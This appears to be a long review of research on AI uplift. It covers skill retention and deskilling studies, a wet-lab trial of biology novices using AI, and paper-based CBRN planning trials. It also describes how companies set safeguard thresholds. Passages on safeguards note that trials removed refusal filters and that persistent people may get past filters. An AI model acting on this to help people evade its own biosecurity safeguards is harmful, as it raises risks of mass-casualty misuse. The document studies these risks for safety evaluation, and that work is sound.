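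Some tests given after people lose access to AI don't show whether they have become better at solving new problems. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) found that people kept part of the gain from AI after losing access, and found no sign of harm. But the follow-up asked about the problem they had just worked on, so someone could do well by remembering the AI's answer.

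### Call-center workers during outages

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) provides evidence from ordinary jobs in customer support. The AI system sometimes failed for a few minutes to a few hours, and agents had to answer customers without its suggestions. If they had merely been copying the AI, their chats during these outages should have become as slow as before they got it.

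During AI outages, agents' chats were about 15 to 25 percent shorter than before they had AI. Agents who had used the system for one month were not much faster during an outage than they had been originally, but those who had used it for three months were. The improvement appeared only among agents who had followed the AI's suggestions closely from the start.

These estimates are noisy, and learning alone can't easily explain them. Chats were only 10 to 15 percent shorter when the system was working, and it would be odd if agents were faster without the AI than with it. Outages were rare and not random, so the chats during them may have been easier. Agents also got the AI back within hours, and the researchers had no data on whether individual chats solved the customer's problem. The results are fairly good evidence that agents did not become helpless without the AI, and weaker evidence that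 they learned lasting skills from it.

Support agents may have had better conditions for learning than the Turkish students. They saw how customers reacted to each suggestion and handled similar problems every day. They also adopted only about 38 percent of the suggestions, so they still made decisions themselves. That share rose over time, even among agents who had ignored most suggestions at first, which is the opposite of what a novelty effect would produce. The study does not show which of these conditions mattered.

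### Colonoscopy in Poland and Norway

Students and new programmers who use AI may fail to learn a skill, and experienced workers may lose one they already have. Researchers call the second problem deskilling, and the best-known evidence of it comes from four Polish clinics that began using AI in late 2021 to mark possible growths on the doctor's screen during colonoscopies.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers only examinations done without AI, by 19 doctors who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before the clinics introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4 percent of 795 patients. In the three months afterward, they did so in 22.4 percent of 648 patients, a drop of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence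 interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The study is observational, and more than the software changed between the two periods it compares. Poland suspended its national colonoscopy screening program on January 1, 2022, which let the clinics take more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of procedures rose from 795 to 1,382. The later patients were somewhat younger, and younger people have fewer adenomas. Adjusting for age and sex did not remove the decline, but the clinics' records lacked a reason for the examination for 37 percent of patients, so the two groups could still differ in other ways. The detection rate also fell most at the clinics where it had been highest, which would happen if some of those high rates were due to luck.

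Examinations with AI in the later period found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients, also below the original 28.4 percent. Either the doctors had become worse by more than the AI could make up for, or the later patients had fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues argue that experienced doctors' skills would be unlikely to change within a few months for reasons other than AI. But if those skills are so stable, that is also a reason to doubt that AI could erode them so quickly, unless it made doctors less attentive rather than less able.

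Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and counted how many found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
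| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Pedersen and colleagues found neither deskilling nor lasting improvement. The inexperienced doctors seem to have kept more than half of their gain, but this is misleading because three of them, who had below-average original rates, did few examinations in the last period. Even if every doctor had returned to their original rate, the group's figure would have been 35.8 percent.

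For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval allows for a decline of up to about 5 percentage points, which is slightly smaller in relative terms than the decline in Poland. The Norwegian study has the advantage of removing the AI, while the Polish doctors kept switching between days with and without it. But it also lacked a control group, and every doctor went through the three periods in the same order. Deskilling remains possible, but the two studies together don't prove it.

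### How few trials follow people for six months

No trial published in 2026 appears to have randomly assigned people to use AI, taken it away, and tested their own skills at least six months later. A few studies come close. The inexperienced Norwegian doctors did their post-AI examinations an average of six months after their examinations with AI, but they were not randomly assigned. *When Workout Buddies Are Virtual* (2026), a randomized trial of AI exercise companions, followed people for three months after the support ended.

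*Directional AI Advice* (2026) tracked patients for three to six months after a randomized trial that gave some of them access to a medical chatbot. The chatbot had no lasting effect on how doctors practiced, but its effect on patients' diagnostic tests persisted. This doesn't necessarily mean that patients learned anything, since they may have consulted other AI tools afterward.

An earlier program in Nigeria had more encouraging results. Students who had received AI tutoring did better in their final exams months after it ended, including in subjects it had not covered, according to The Decoder. Many had never used a computer before and also learned basic computer skills in the program, so it is unclear how much the AI itself contributed.

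For two months, Corbett and Tangen followed 375 people who held a strong misconception about psychology. A third talked to an AI that addressed the misconception, a third had a neutral conversation with an AI, and a third read a textbook passage. Immediately afterward, belief in the misconception was 36.6 points lower, on a 100-point scale, in the group whose AI addressed it than in the neutral group. Two months later, the gap was 20.8 points. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues estimate that about 62 percent of this 15.8-point change came from the neutral group, whose belief declined without any correction, and that the other 6 points came from people returning to their old belief.

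Studies without random assignment can cover longer periods. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports that after ChatGPT's release, students did worse on supervised tests of word problems, which are easy to give to a chatbot, and seemed to do better on unsupervised tests of them. This could be because they let AI do their practice problems, but other changes in schooling over the same years could also have affected the scores.

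Long trials are difficult because few people will go without AI for six months. Researchers could let everyone use it after the first few weeks and remove it only on the day of the final test. The trial would then measure the effect of getting AI earlier, much as the Head Start study measured the effect of starting a year earlier for children who applied at age three.

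## A laboratory trial of AI help for biology novices

In most biology laboratories, an AI model can only give advice, and a person has to do the work by hand. Models now beat many experts on written biology tests, but it is unclear how much of that knowledge a novice can use. Active Site, a nonprofit that measures what AI can do in synthetic biology, tested this in the summer of 2025 with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. Access to AI did not measurably increase the share who completed the main tasks. But so few people completed them, with or without AI, that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit.

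### Eight weeks without an instructor

The trial ran from June 26 to August 22, 2025, in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions. Most were undergraduates, and about half came from biological fields, but none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 77 participants to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

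The AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, without the filters that normally screen for dangerous requests. The control group could search the web, watch videos and read forums, but the researchers blocked all known AI tools, including the AI summaries in search results. Only four people in the control group reported using AI even occasionally. The two groups' access to AI therefore differed much more clearly than in the first pilots of Shen and Tamkin's programming experiment, where a quarter or more of the control group used AI anyway.

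The trial had five tasks: a warm-up in measuring liquids, three core tasks (growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus), and a final measurement task. The core tasks stand in for the skills needed to make a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants knew what they had to produce but had to work out how. They could try as often as they liked, and the staff who graded the results did not know which group each result came from.

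### Results on the five tasks

The main outcome was the share of people who completed all three core tasks. Four people in the AI group and five in the control group did so. The table also lists the rates for each task, which Active Site published in its own summary.

| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
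| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Final measurement task | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The P-value for the main outcome was 0.759. Because the test was one-sided, this means that if AI made no difference, the AI group would do at least this well by chance about three times in four.

The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant. The difference in growing cells came closest (P = 0.059), and the AI group also succeeded at that task about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the difference on that task was significant, with success rates of 80 percent in the AI group and 63 percent in the other group. But this comparison leaves out the people who quit, and the researchers did not adjust for having tested several tasks.

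The researchers also divided the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because a person who never starts a task misses every later step in it, so a lead at the first step tends to show up again at the next ones. It is still fairly good evidence that AI helped people start, which is useful to a novice who has more than eight weeks.

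Hong and colleagues then combined all five tasks in one statistical model. As with the estimates for individual welfare offices, the model moves each task's noisy result toward the average. It estimates that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95 percent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If the model is right, there is a 95 percent probability that the true figure is in that range. For completing all three core tasks, the estimate is 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

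The model's estimate favors AI on the core tasks, even though fewer people in the AI group completed them. The raw comparison depends on nine people, while the model also uses the results of everyone who passed one or two tasks. Using those partial results is sensible, but the researchers turned to this analysis only after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less confidence than one planned in advance. "Typical task" is also too broad a term for an average over five tasks in one laboratory.

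### What nine successes can show

The researchers had expected 18.8 percent of the control group and 40.4 percent of the AI group to complete the core tasks. To have a 90 percent chance of detecting such a difference, a trial needs roughly this many people per group:

n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the success rates in the two groups, 1.645 corresponds to the one-sided 5 percent significance level, and 1.282 corresponds to the 90 percent chance of detection. With the expected rates, n is about 72, close to the 75 the researchers planned for.

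The tasks turned out to be much harder. If AI doubled the odds of success, the completion rate would rise from 6.6 to about 12.3 percent. By the same formula, detecting that increase would take roughly 440 people per group, about six times as many as the trial had. The researchers calculated that the actual trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting an effect of this size. If AI had tripled the odds, the chance would have been 73 percent.

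With five successes in the control group, the AI group would have needed about 13 to reach statistical significance. Because these counts are so small, the AI group would finish behind the control group by chance in about one trial out of twelve, even if AI doubled the odds of success.

The successes also seem to have come from a few unusually capable people. Participants had to pass the cell task before starting the virus task, so anyone who passed both the virus task and the DNA task had finished the core tasks. If success on those two tasks were unrelated, about two people in each group would have passed both, but four did in one group and five in the other. A group could therefore have come out ahead because it happened to get one or two more of these people.

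The finding of "no significant difference" is thus compatible with AI either doubling the success rate or lowering it. Without the pooled model, the 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio of the two completion rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62.

The trial is more informative about the share of novices who succeed. Four successes among 77 people imply a completion rate between about 2 and 13 percent for novices with AI under these conditions. If the true rate had been the 40 percent the researchers planned for, about 31 people would have succeeded. For someone worried about misuse, the upper limit of 13 percent may matter more than the ratio, because doubling a very low success rate still leaves most people failing. That limit is less reassuring if a great many people might try.

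### What the forecasters expected

In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the share of each group that would complete the core tasks. The forecasters were 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The table shows the median forecasts.

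| Forecasters | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. Virologists know the most about the work but were the furthest off, mainly because they overestimated what novices could do with only the internet. The ratio between their two forecasts was 1.3, the smallest in the table and about the same as the pooled model's estimate for the core tasks. With only 17 virologists this could be a coincidence, but it shows that a forecaster can be roughly right about how much AI adds while being badly wrong about how many people will succeed.

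Three months later, 65 of the forecasters answered again, knowing the trial's result. Their median probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. Twenty-six lowered their forecast, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. This modest change seems right, since the trial ruled out a very large effect in one setting but left a moderate one possible.

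The forecasters also predicted what would happen if Active Site repeated the trial with newer models. Their median forecast for the AI group was 7 percent in 2026 and 11 percent in 2030. They assumed slow progress and made these predictions before anyone had published an analysis of why the AI group did so poorly.

### Wrong advice in the transcripts

The trial's disappointing result had two obvious explanations. Laboratory work may depend on tacit knowledge, which people acquire by practice and cannot easily get from text, or the models may have given bad advice. In November 2026, researchers at SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and RAND, a research organization, published an analysis of participants' conversations with the models. It supports the second explanation more than the original paper did.

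Rodriguez and colleagues looked closely at the DNA task. Before any work by hand, participants had to choose the right components and method, which they could do entirely on a computer. According to the original data, 56 people in the AI group requested the right components, but only 12 completed the task. It looked as if most of them had known what to do but lacked the skill to do it.

However, many of the 56 had requested several components, including wrong ones, and their notebooks showed that many of them then used the wrong ones. By their last attempt, only 29 were using a combination and method that could have worked. Twelve of those 29 (41 percent) succeeded, compared with 21 percent of the original 56.

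So hands-on work was a smaller obstacle than it first seemed, though 41 percent probably overestimates how well the rest of the group would have done. The people who chose correctly may have been more careful or more able, and some of the others might have failed at the bench anyway. If all 60 people who requested any components had chosen correctly and succeeded at the same rate as the 29 who did, about 25 would have completed the task, or 32 percent of the AI group. If everyone who chose wrongly would have failed regardless, the figure would have stayed at 16 percent. With perfect advice on this step, the AI group's completion rate would therefore have been between 16 and 32 percent, compared with 18 percent in the control group.

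Better advice about DNA alone would have done less for the main outcome, the share of participants who completed all three core tasks. Only 18 percent of the AI group completed the virus task, which was one of the three, so better DNA advice could not have raised that group's share above 18 percent.

Bad advice from AI also cannot explain why most of the control group, who had no AI, failed at the same task. The transcripts are better evidence of why AI helped so little than of why the work was hard.

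### Why better advice is not yet a measured effect

Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models avoid several of the 2025 models' mistakes and handle badly written questions much better, which matters because novices are likely to ask such questions. Both findings are good reasons to expect a larger effect in a new trial.

But they are findings about the models' answers, and an uplift study measures what people manage to do. A novice has to ask about the right problem, give the model enough information, follow the answer and do the work competently. If a model's advice on some step is right 40 percent of the time, 70 percent of users follow right advice, and 40 percent of those who follow it succeed, then about 11 percent of users succeed. If a newer model is right 90 percent of the time and nothing else changes, 25 percent succeed. If the newer model's answers are so long that only 40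 percent of users follow them, 14 percent succeed. Nobody has measured these rates for current models and novices, and a better model might also raise the success rate among those who follow its advice by helping them correct their mistakes.

People in Active Site's trial seemed to have trouble getting help from the AI models they had. Forty percent of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work, and those who used AI more did no better at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, the AI group became less convinced that AI helped, while the group without it became more convinced that it would have. This is almost the reverse of METR's first programming trial, where developers still believed AI had saved them time after it had slowed them down. Perhaps the results differ because a failed experiment is easier to notice than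 a delay in programming.

Tests of AI models on their own have the same limitation. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, introduces 100 tasks in which models interpret raw experimental data. A high score would show that a model can interpret the data, but not that a beginner using the model would produce better data.

Physical work may also become a tighter bottleneck as AI improves the other steps in research, as code review did for software companies. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a survey of 637 scientists in which about 44 percent reported that their main bottleneck had moved toward later stages, such as experiments and data collection. The respondents were working scientists recruited through online panels, so the survey is only indirect evidence about novices. But it is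 consistent with the much larger effects that Zhang and colleagues found for novices on computer-based biology tasks.

### The Los Alamos pilot and other laboratory evidence

The only other published laboratory trial with novices appears to be a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten employees without laboratory experience to carry out a common three-day procedure. Five could use the internet and OpenAI's o1 model, and the other five could use only the internet.

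On the first attempt, three people with AI and one without it completed the procedure. After a second attempt, the totals were four with AI and three without. A final test confirmed the intended product for three of the four with AI and two of the three without. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a first-attempt gap at least this large in AI's favor about a quarter of the time. An expert helped participants in both groups who got stuck, which probably narrowed the gap. The results are consistent with a large benefit, a small one or none.

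The pilot is more useful for what the researchers observed. In early tests, a version of ChatGPT that could see and talk kept telling people to press a red button on equipment that had none. This problem seemed to go away with o1, but people complained that its long answers slowed them down.

Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that uplift studies should aim for detailed description rather than statistical significance, because people vary too much and the trials will usually be too small. They are right that a single yes-or-no test discards most of the information in such a trial, but description cannot replace comparison with a control group. Observers who watched only the AI group in Cambridge would have seen people grow cells with AI's help and might have credited AI with all of their success, although more than half of the control group also grew cells.

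They also recommend tasks that hardly anyone can complete without AI, since an easy task leaves no room for improvement. Their own task was probably too easy, because three of the five people without AI completed it. Active Site's core tasks were too hard. A very hard task works well if AI makes a large difference, but if nearly everyone still fails with AI, the trial needs far more people. Counting intermediate steps, as both teams did, is a reasonable compromise.

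The UK AI Security Institute has also concluded that novices can complete difficult laboratory work with help from an AI model, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. This does not show uplift without a success rate for a comparable group that had no AI. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) does give a comparison, in which AI multiplied novices' odds of producing a workable plan by 4.7, but that was for writing the plan, not for carrying it out. The institute hopes to release more of its laboratory findings. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review published in September, still describes the evidence on laboratory tasks as mixed.

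### Other laboratories and later models

Active Site's trial had one site, so it cannot show how much the effect of AI varies between laboratories. The interval from 0.74 to 2.62 allows for differences among people and among tasks, but not among laboratories. The design also fixed several other conditions:

- Participants were novices, mostly students, who had agreed to spend eight weeks on the work.
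- They had 156 hours in total and could not study or use AI for the tasks at home.
- They worked alone, without an instructor or colleagues.
- The laboratory supplied the equipment and materials, and the tasks did not have to fit together into one project.

Some of these conditions probably make AI look more useful than it would be elsewhere. The control group could not ask a friend or post a question on a forum, as people without AI can outside the trial. In a laboratory with a helpful supervisor, AI might add little, just as a new school added little in villages that already had one. The researchers also removed filters that ordinary users would face.

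Other conditions could make AI look less useful. The AI group was ahead on most steps when time ran out, so more of them might have finished in a longer trial. People with months of practice using a model might also get more out of it than students with four hours of training. Supplying everything ready for use could shift the result in either direction. AI might be good at helping people plan and equip a project, but having to do that work would also give them more chances to fail. Neither laboratory trial tested whether experienced biologists gain more than novices.

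*Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn written requests into experiments and machines do the physical work. It would be a very different site from the one in Cambridge, and it could reduce the need for manual skill, which was a serious obstacle for people in Cambridge. But people built and stocked the Shanghai laboratory, fixed some of its failures and interpreted some of its results. The study also did not measure how much the laboratory would help a novice.

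Newer models are the most obvious reason to repeat the trial. The available models changed even during the original, when OpenAI released GPT-5 about two weeks before the end and participants could switch to it. In an essay for METR, Luca Righetti, a co-author of the trial, proposes running trials like this every six months. The first cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, but he expects later ones to go faster, and adding another model to a trial costs relatively little once the participants are there.

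*Bio hazards* (2026), a news article from May, reports that Active Site scheduled a follow-up for later in 2026. No results appear to be public yet. If the follow-up finds a higher success rate with AI, the newer models will be only one possible reason, because students in 2026 also have more practice with AI than those in 2025 had. A new control group would show how well novices now do without AI. Giving a third group the 2025 models, if the companies still offer them, would show how much of any change came from the models.

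## Biology trials on paper and computer, and the risk decisions they inform

Most trials of AI help in biology take place outside the laboratory. Participants answer questions, write code or draft a plan, and graders score the result. These trials cost much less than the laboratory trial in Cambridge, and some have found much larger effects. AI developers run them on new models and use the results to decide which safeguards they need.

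### Novices on eight sets of computer tasks

Zhang and colleagues, most of them at SecureBio or the AI data company Scale AI, gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of biology tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Participants had either the internet alone or the internet and several leading models from 2025.

With AI, novices' adjusted accuracy rose from about 5 percent to just over 17 percent, or roughly 3.5 times. The reported figure of 4.16 times is probably an odds ratio, because it is higher than this and its 95 percent confidence interval, 2.63 to 6.87, is for an odds ratio. The effect is large, but even with AI the typical novice got most answers wrong.

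Six of the eight task sets were short written or multiple-choice questions, and only 10 people answered them, alternating between working with and without AI. The other 47 participants could program, and most of them did a single longer task. Because the estimate for the short questions is based on many answers from few people, it is weak evidence of how much the benefit would vary among other novices.

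AI improved scores on seven of the eight sets. The exception was a long virology design task, on which the control group scored 58 percent and the AI group 53 percent. The researchers gave every participant the key scientific paper, so the control group already had much of what an AI could have found. The researchers also accidentally left out part of the instructions, which makes this result harder to interpret.

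Novices with AI outscored experts on three of the four sets with expert scores. On a virology troubleshooting test, novices scored 5 percent without AI and 28 percent with it, while experts scored 22 percent. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not use AI or ask colleagues.

The models often scored higher alone than novices did when using them. On a molecular biology test, novices with AI scored 25 percent and the AI alone scored 49 percent, so the novices were missing correct answers that the models could have given them. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, novices with AI did better than the best model alone, 28 percent to 21 percent, though a few participants had found the questions online, which may have helped them.

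### Written plans

The first trials of written plans found little effect from AI. In a 2024 RAND study, 15 teams planned a fictional biological attack, and access to LLMs from summer 2023 made no significant difference to how workable their plans were (P = 0.64), according to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI's 2024 trial of GPT-4 included 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students. With AI, the PhDs' answers scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy on a ten-point scale and the students' answers scored 0.25 points higher, but neither gain was statistically significant.

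Later models seem to help more. In April 2026, Anthropic published the system card (a report on a model's abilities and risks) for Claude Mythos Preview. In one trial, PhD-level biologists without weapons expertise had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for a difficult virology procedure from the scientific literature. Graders checked for 18 critical failures, any of which would ruin the procedure.

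| Who wrote the protocol | Number | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 (earlier trial) | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Mythos Preview working alone | 5 | 4.0 |

Six biologists with only the internet did significantly worse than the Mythos Preview group. The comparisons between models are less certain. People with Opus 4.6 made more critical errors than people with Opus 4.5, perhaps by chance or because the Opus 4.5 group could spread its 16 hours over four days instead of three.

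Nobody wrote a complete protocol, and even the best ones had two critical failures. Two are enough to make a protocol fail, so the lower average number of critical failures doesn't show that anyone came closer to a working result. Anthropic had decided that an average below 1.8 would be notable.

Anthropic measures uplift against the tools available in 2023, when AI was much weaker. That is appropriate for judging how much AI has changed the risk overall. A comparison with models people can already use is better for judging how much risk releasing one more model would add.

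In June 2026, Anthropic reported an exercise with a later model, Claude Mythos 5. Six teams, each with a PhD-level biologist and an expert in using LLMs, designed ways to protect a crop from a hypothetical disease. Two of the three teams with a generalist biologist outscored all three teams with a plant-disease specialist. Anthropic suggests that AI canceled out the specialists' advantage. But every team had AI, so the exercise cannot show how large that advantage would have been without it. If the two kinds of team were equally good, generalists would still take the top two places one time in five.

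When Anthropic ran a similar exercise with Claude Mythos 5.1, specialists scored slightly higher than generalists with AI, although graders could not reliably tell the two groups' plans apart. Together, the exercises are reasonable evidence that generalists with AI can come close to specialists on this kind of task, but not that AI closed the gap.

Gupta and colleagues ran a much larger trial for Amazon, with 527 people who mostly had a little college science but no degree in the field. Participants wrote plans for fictional chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear scenarios, but nobody carried the plans out. One group used only a search engine, and another also had a pre-release AI model. A third planned with a search engine on the first day and revised the plan with AI on the second. Experts graded the plans without knowing who had used AI.

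Amazon counted an effect as "material uplift" only if AI improved the same measure for both new and revised plans. Each improvement had to be statistically significant and at least 10 percent of the scale. Radiological plans met this standard, but biological plans did not. The same model's effect thus seemed to depend on the field, even in trials with nearly the same design.

In the revision test, nobody spent a second day revising a plan without AI, so some of the improvement could have come from the extra day. Amazon also requires that AI improve new plans, which guards against declaring uplift because of the extra day alone.

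### From a better plan to a working result

A written plan is one link in a chain. A simple model multiplies the chances of success at each step:

overall success = plan × materials × laboratory work × correcting mistakes

Suppose the chances for a novice without AI are 20, 50, 20 and 50 percent, so overall success is 1 percent. If AI doubles the chance of a sound plan to 40 percent and changes nothing else, overall success rises to 2 percent. Both chances double, but the gain is 20 percentage points on paper and one point in the laboratory.

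In a trial of written plans with 77 people in each group, the expected number of successes is about 15 without AI and 31 with it, an obvious difference. In a laboratory trial of the same size, the expected numbers are about 0.8 and 1.5. Hong and colleagues' inconclusive laboratory result is therefore compatible with the large effect on computer tasks.

Overall success may also fail to double, because the people who need AI to write a sound plan may be worse at the later steps. Without AI, 200 of 1,000 novices would write a sound plan, and 10 of those would finish. Suppose AI helps another 200 write a sound plan, but only 2 of them finish. Sound plans would double from 200 to 400, but the number of people who finish would rise only 20 percent, from 10 to 12.

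Tests of a single step can also make AI look less useful than it is. If AI raised the chance of success at each of the four steps by a fifth, the chance of overall success would roughly double, since 1.2⁴ is about 2.07, but a trial of any one step would find only a gain of a fifth.

Researchers disagree about how much protection the laboratory steps provide. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) argues that safety assessments create a false sense of security when they rely on the difficulty of acquiring tacit knowledge. One of its examples is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive. His case shows that a determined person can sometimes succeed at difficult practical work, but not how often people like him fail. It also involved chemistry, where the practical obstacles may differ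 from those in biology.

### Average volunteers and rare attackers

Trials usually report an average result across volunteers, but the risk of misuse depends on the few people who want to cause serious harm, especially the most capable and persistent of them.

An average can hide a large effect on a few people. In Amazon's biology trial, 49 people wrote new plans with AI. If AI had raised one person's score by 60 points on a 100-point scale and left the others unchanged, the average would have risen by 1.2 points, far below the 10 points needed for material uplift.

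Small trials are also unlikely to include such people. A group of 12, the size of the Mythos Preview group, has an 11 percent chance of including anyone from the most capable 1 percent of the population it was drawn from. The best result in a small trial is therefore not a safe upper limit on what people can do with the model.

Persistence can also raise the chance of success. If each attempt at a task has a 1 percent chance of success, someone who makes 20 independent attempts has an 18 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, because a person who lacks an essential skill may fail every time, while another may learn from each failure. Researchers can't tell these two people apart in a trial that ends after 16 hours.

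Volunteers also have advantages that an attacker may lack. They can ask for supplies openly, and they don't have to hide their work. The average result for volunteers could therefore overestimate or underestimate the result for attackers.

Companies can instead study people who have misused their models. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) describes such cases and tries to judge how much AI added to the speed, scale and depth of the harm. These are the right people to study, but there is no control group, so we can only guess what they would have achieved without AI.

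### Whether to test novices or experts

The main argument for testing novices is that there are so many of them. Suppose that for every expert who wants to cause harm, there are 1,000 novices who want to. If AI raises the expert's chance of success by 5 percentage points, that adds 0.05 expected successes. The novices together add 0.01 if AI raises each one's chance by 0.001 points, which is less than the expert adds, but 0.1 if it raises each one's chance by 0.01 points, which is more. No feasible trial could distinguish an effect of 0.001 points from one of 0.01.

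The case for testing experts is that AI may become dangerously useful to them before it does to novices. Experts know what to ask, and a model may only need to fill one gap in their knowledge. By the time novices can complete a whole procedure with AI, people with partial training may have been able to do so for years. Past attackers have often had training. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had members with graduate degrees, and American investigators blamed a biodefense researcher for the 2001 anthrax letters.

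Evidence is mixed on whether people with more expertise gain more from AI. In OpenAI's 2024 trial, the PhDs gained more than the students, though chance could explain the difference. Anthropic observed that users who knew how to challenge Mythos 5.1 caught more of its errors, while others carried them forward. But several experts who tested Mythos Preview thought it helped most where the user knew least. One cautioned that people may not notice errors outside their own field. Similarly, novices in the computer-task study who were completely confident in an answer they had found with AI were right only about 45 percent of the time.

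Experts are harder to study because they differ so much in experience. Researchers could ask each expert to do one task with AI and a similar one without it, in random order, and compare her two results. This requires two equally difficult tasks, and what the expert learns from AI in one may help her in the other. People with some training seem the most useful group to add for catching danger early, because they outnumber experts and have fewer gaps to fill than novices.

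### Safeguards on or off

AI companies train models to refuse dangerous requests and run filters that block some of those requests. Anthropic's trials mostly used model versions without these safeguards, while the computer-task study used models with the safeguards on.

Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6 percent of participants with AI gave no indication of difficulty overcoming safeguards. In the abstract, they write that these participants "reported little difficulty," which is a stronger claim, because some may have had trouble and not mentioned it. Some of the questions also came from general biology tests, which may rarely have triggered refusals.

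Trials without safeguards are better for deciding whether a model needs them. They also show what someone could do with a stolen copy. Anthropic thinks a sophisticated, well-resourced state that made a determined attempt could have a significant chance of getting access to Mythos 5's biological abilities without safeguards. A trial with safeguards is closer to what ordinary users experience, but its result can go out of date as soon as the company changes a filter or someone finds a way around it.

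Suppose AI without safeguards raises the success rate from 1 to 3 percent, and filters stop nine in ten users. The average gain then falls from 2 percentage points to 0.2. But persistent and skilled people are more likely to get past the filters, and they may also benefit most from the model. In that case, the average would make the safeguards look more protective than they are.

A trial with working safeguards reflects real use only if the filters are also running there. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's biological-weapons filters did not cover contractors' conversations for eleven months, until April 2026. Such a trial would have been a poor guide to what those contractors could obtain, though the gap doesn't show that any of them misused a model.

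### How companies use the results

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses CB-1 if it can significantly help people who have basic technical training make and use known weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. It crosses CB-2 if it can replace the scarce expertise that is now the main barrier to developing new ones.

When a model crosses a threshold, developers usually strengthen its protections rather than withhold it. OpenAI's framework works similarly in cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model reached the company's "Critical" level of cyber capability, and OpenAI released it with stronger safeguards.

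Companies also differ in what evidence they require. Anthropic later explained that it first used its stronger protections with Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that its best model would help people with basic science training. It has treated later models as having crossed CB-1 without being certain that they had. Amazon's standard, by contrast, required positive evidence of uplift.

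Suppose a trial finds that AI improves plans by 6 points out of 100, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −2 to 14. Under Amazon's standard, this is not material uplift. A company that has to rule out a gain of 10 points could not do so, and would add safeguards. A small, noisy trial therefore makes it easier to release a model without extra safeguards under Amazon's standard, and harder under the second rule. The second rule is safer when a mistake could be catastrophic, but it can restrict useful research on very little evidence.

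In response to the uplift it found in radiological plans, Amazon trained the model further and updated its filters. In a new test, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds. That is encouraging, but because of the winner's curse, a result that stands out among four fields would tend to be somewhat lower in a second test even without any changes.

For CB-2, Anthropic relies more on judgment. It concluded that Mythos 5 was close to the threshold but had not crossed it, partly because the model was weak at generating new ideas and tended to go along with flawed plans. It also gave less weight to impressive test results, because AI tends to do worse in real work than on well-defined tasks and people often need expertise to use it well. Anthropic could not test whether the model's biological designs would work. It still restricted advanced biology in the public version, Claude Fable 5, and planned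 to give vetted researchers wider access.

The wording of the threshold can matter as much as the trial. In April 2026, the CB-2 threshold applied to any model that could "significantly help" capable groups develop new weapons. Anthropic acknowledged that many models already met a literal reading of this wording because they made people more productive. By June, the test was whether a model could "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, considers substitution a reasonable main scenario but worries about looking only at that one.

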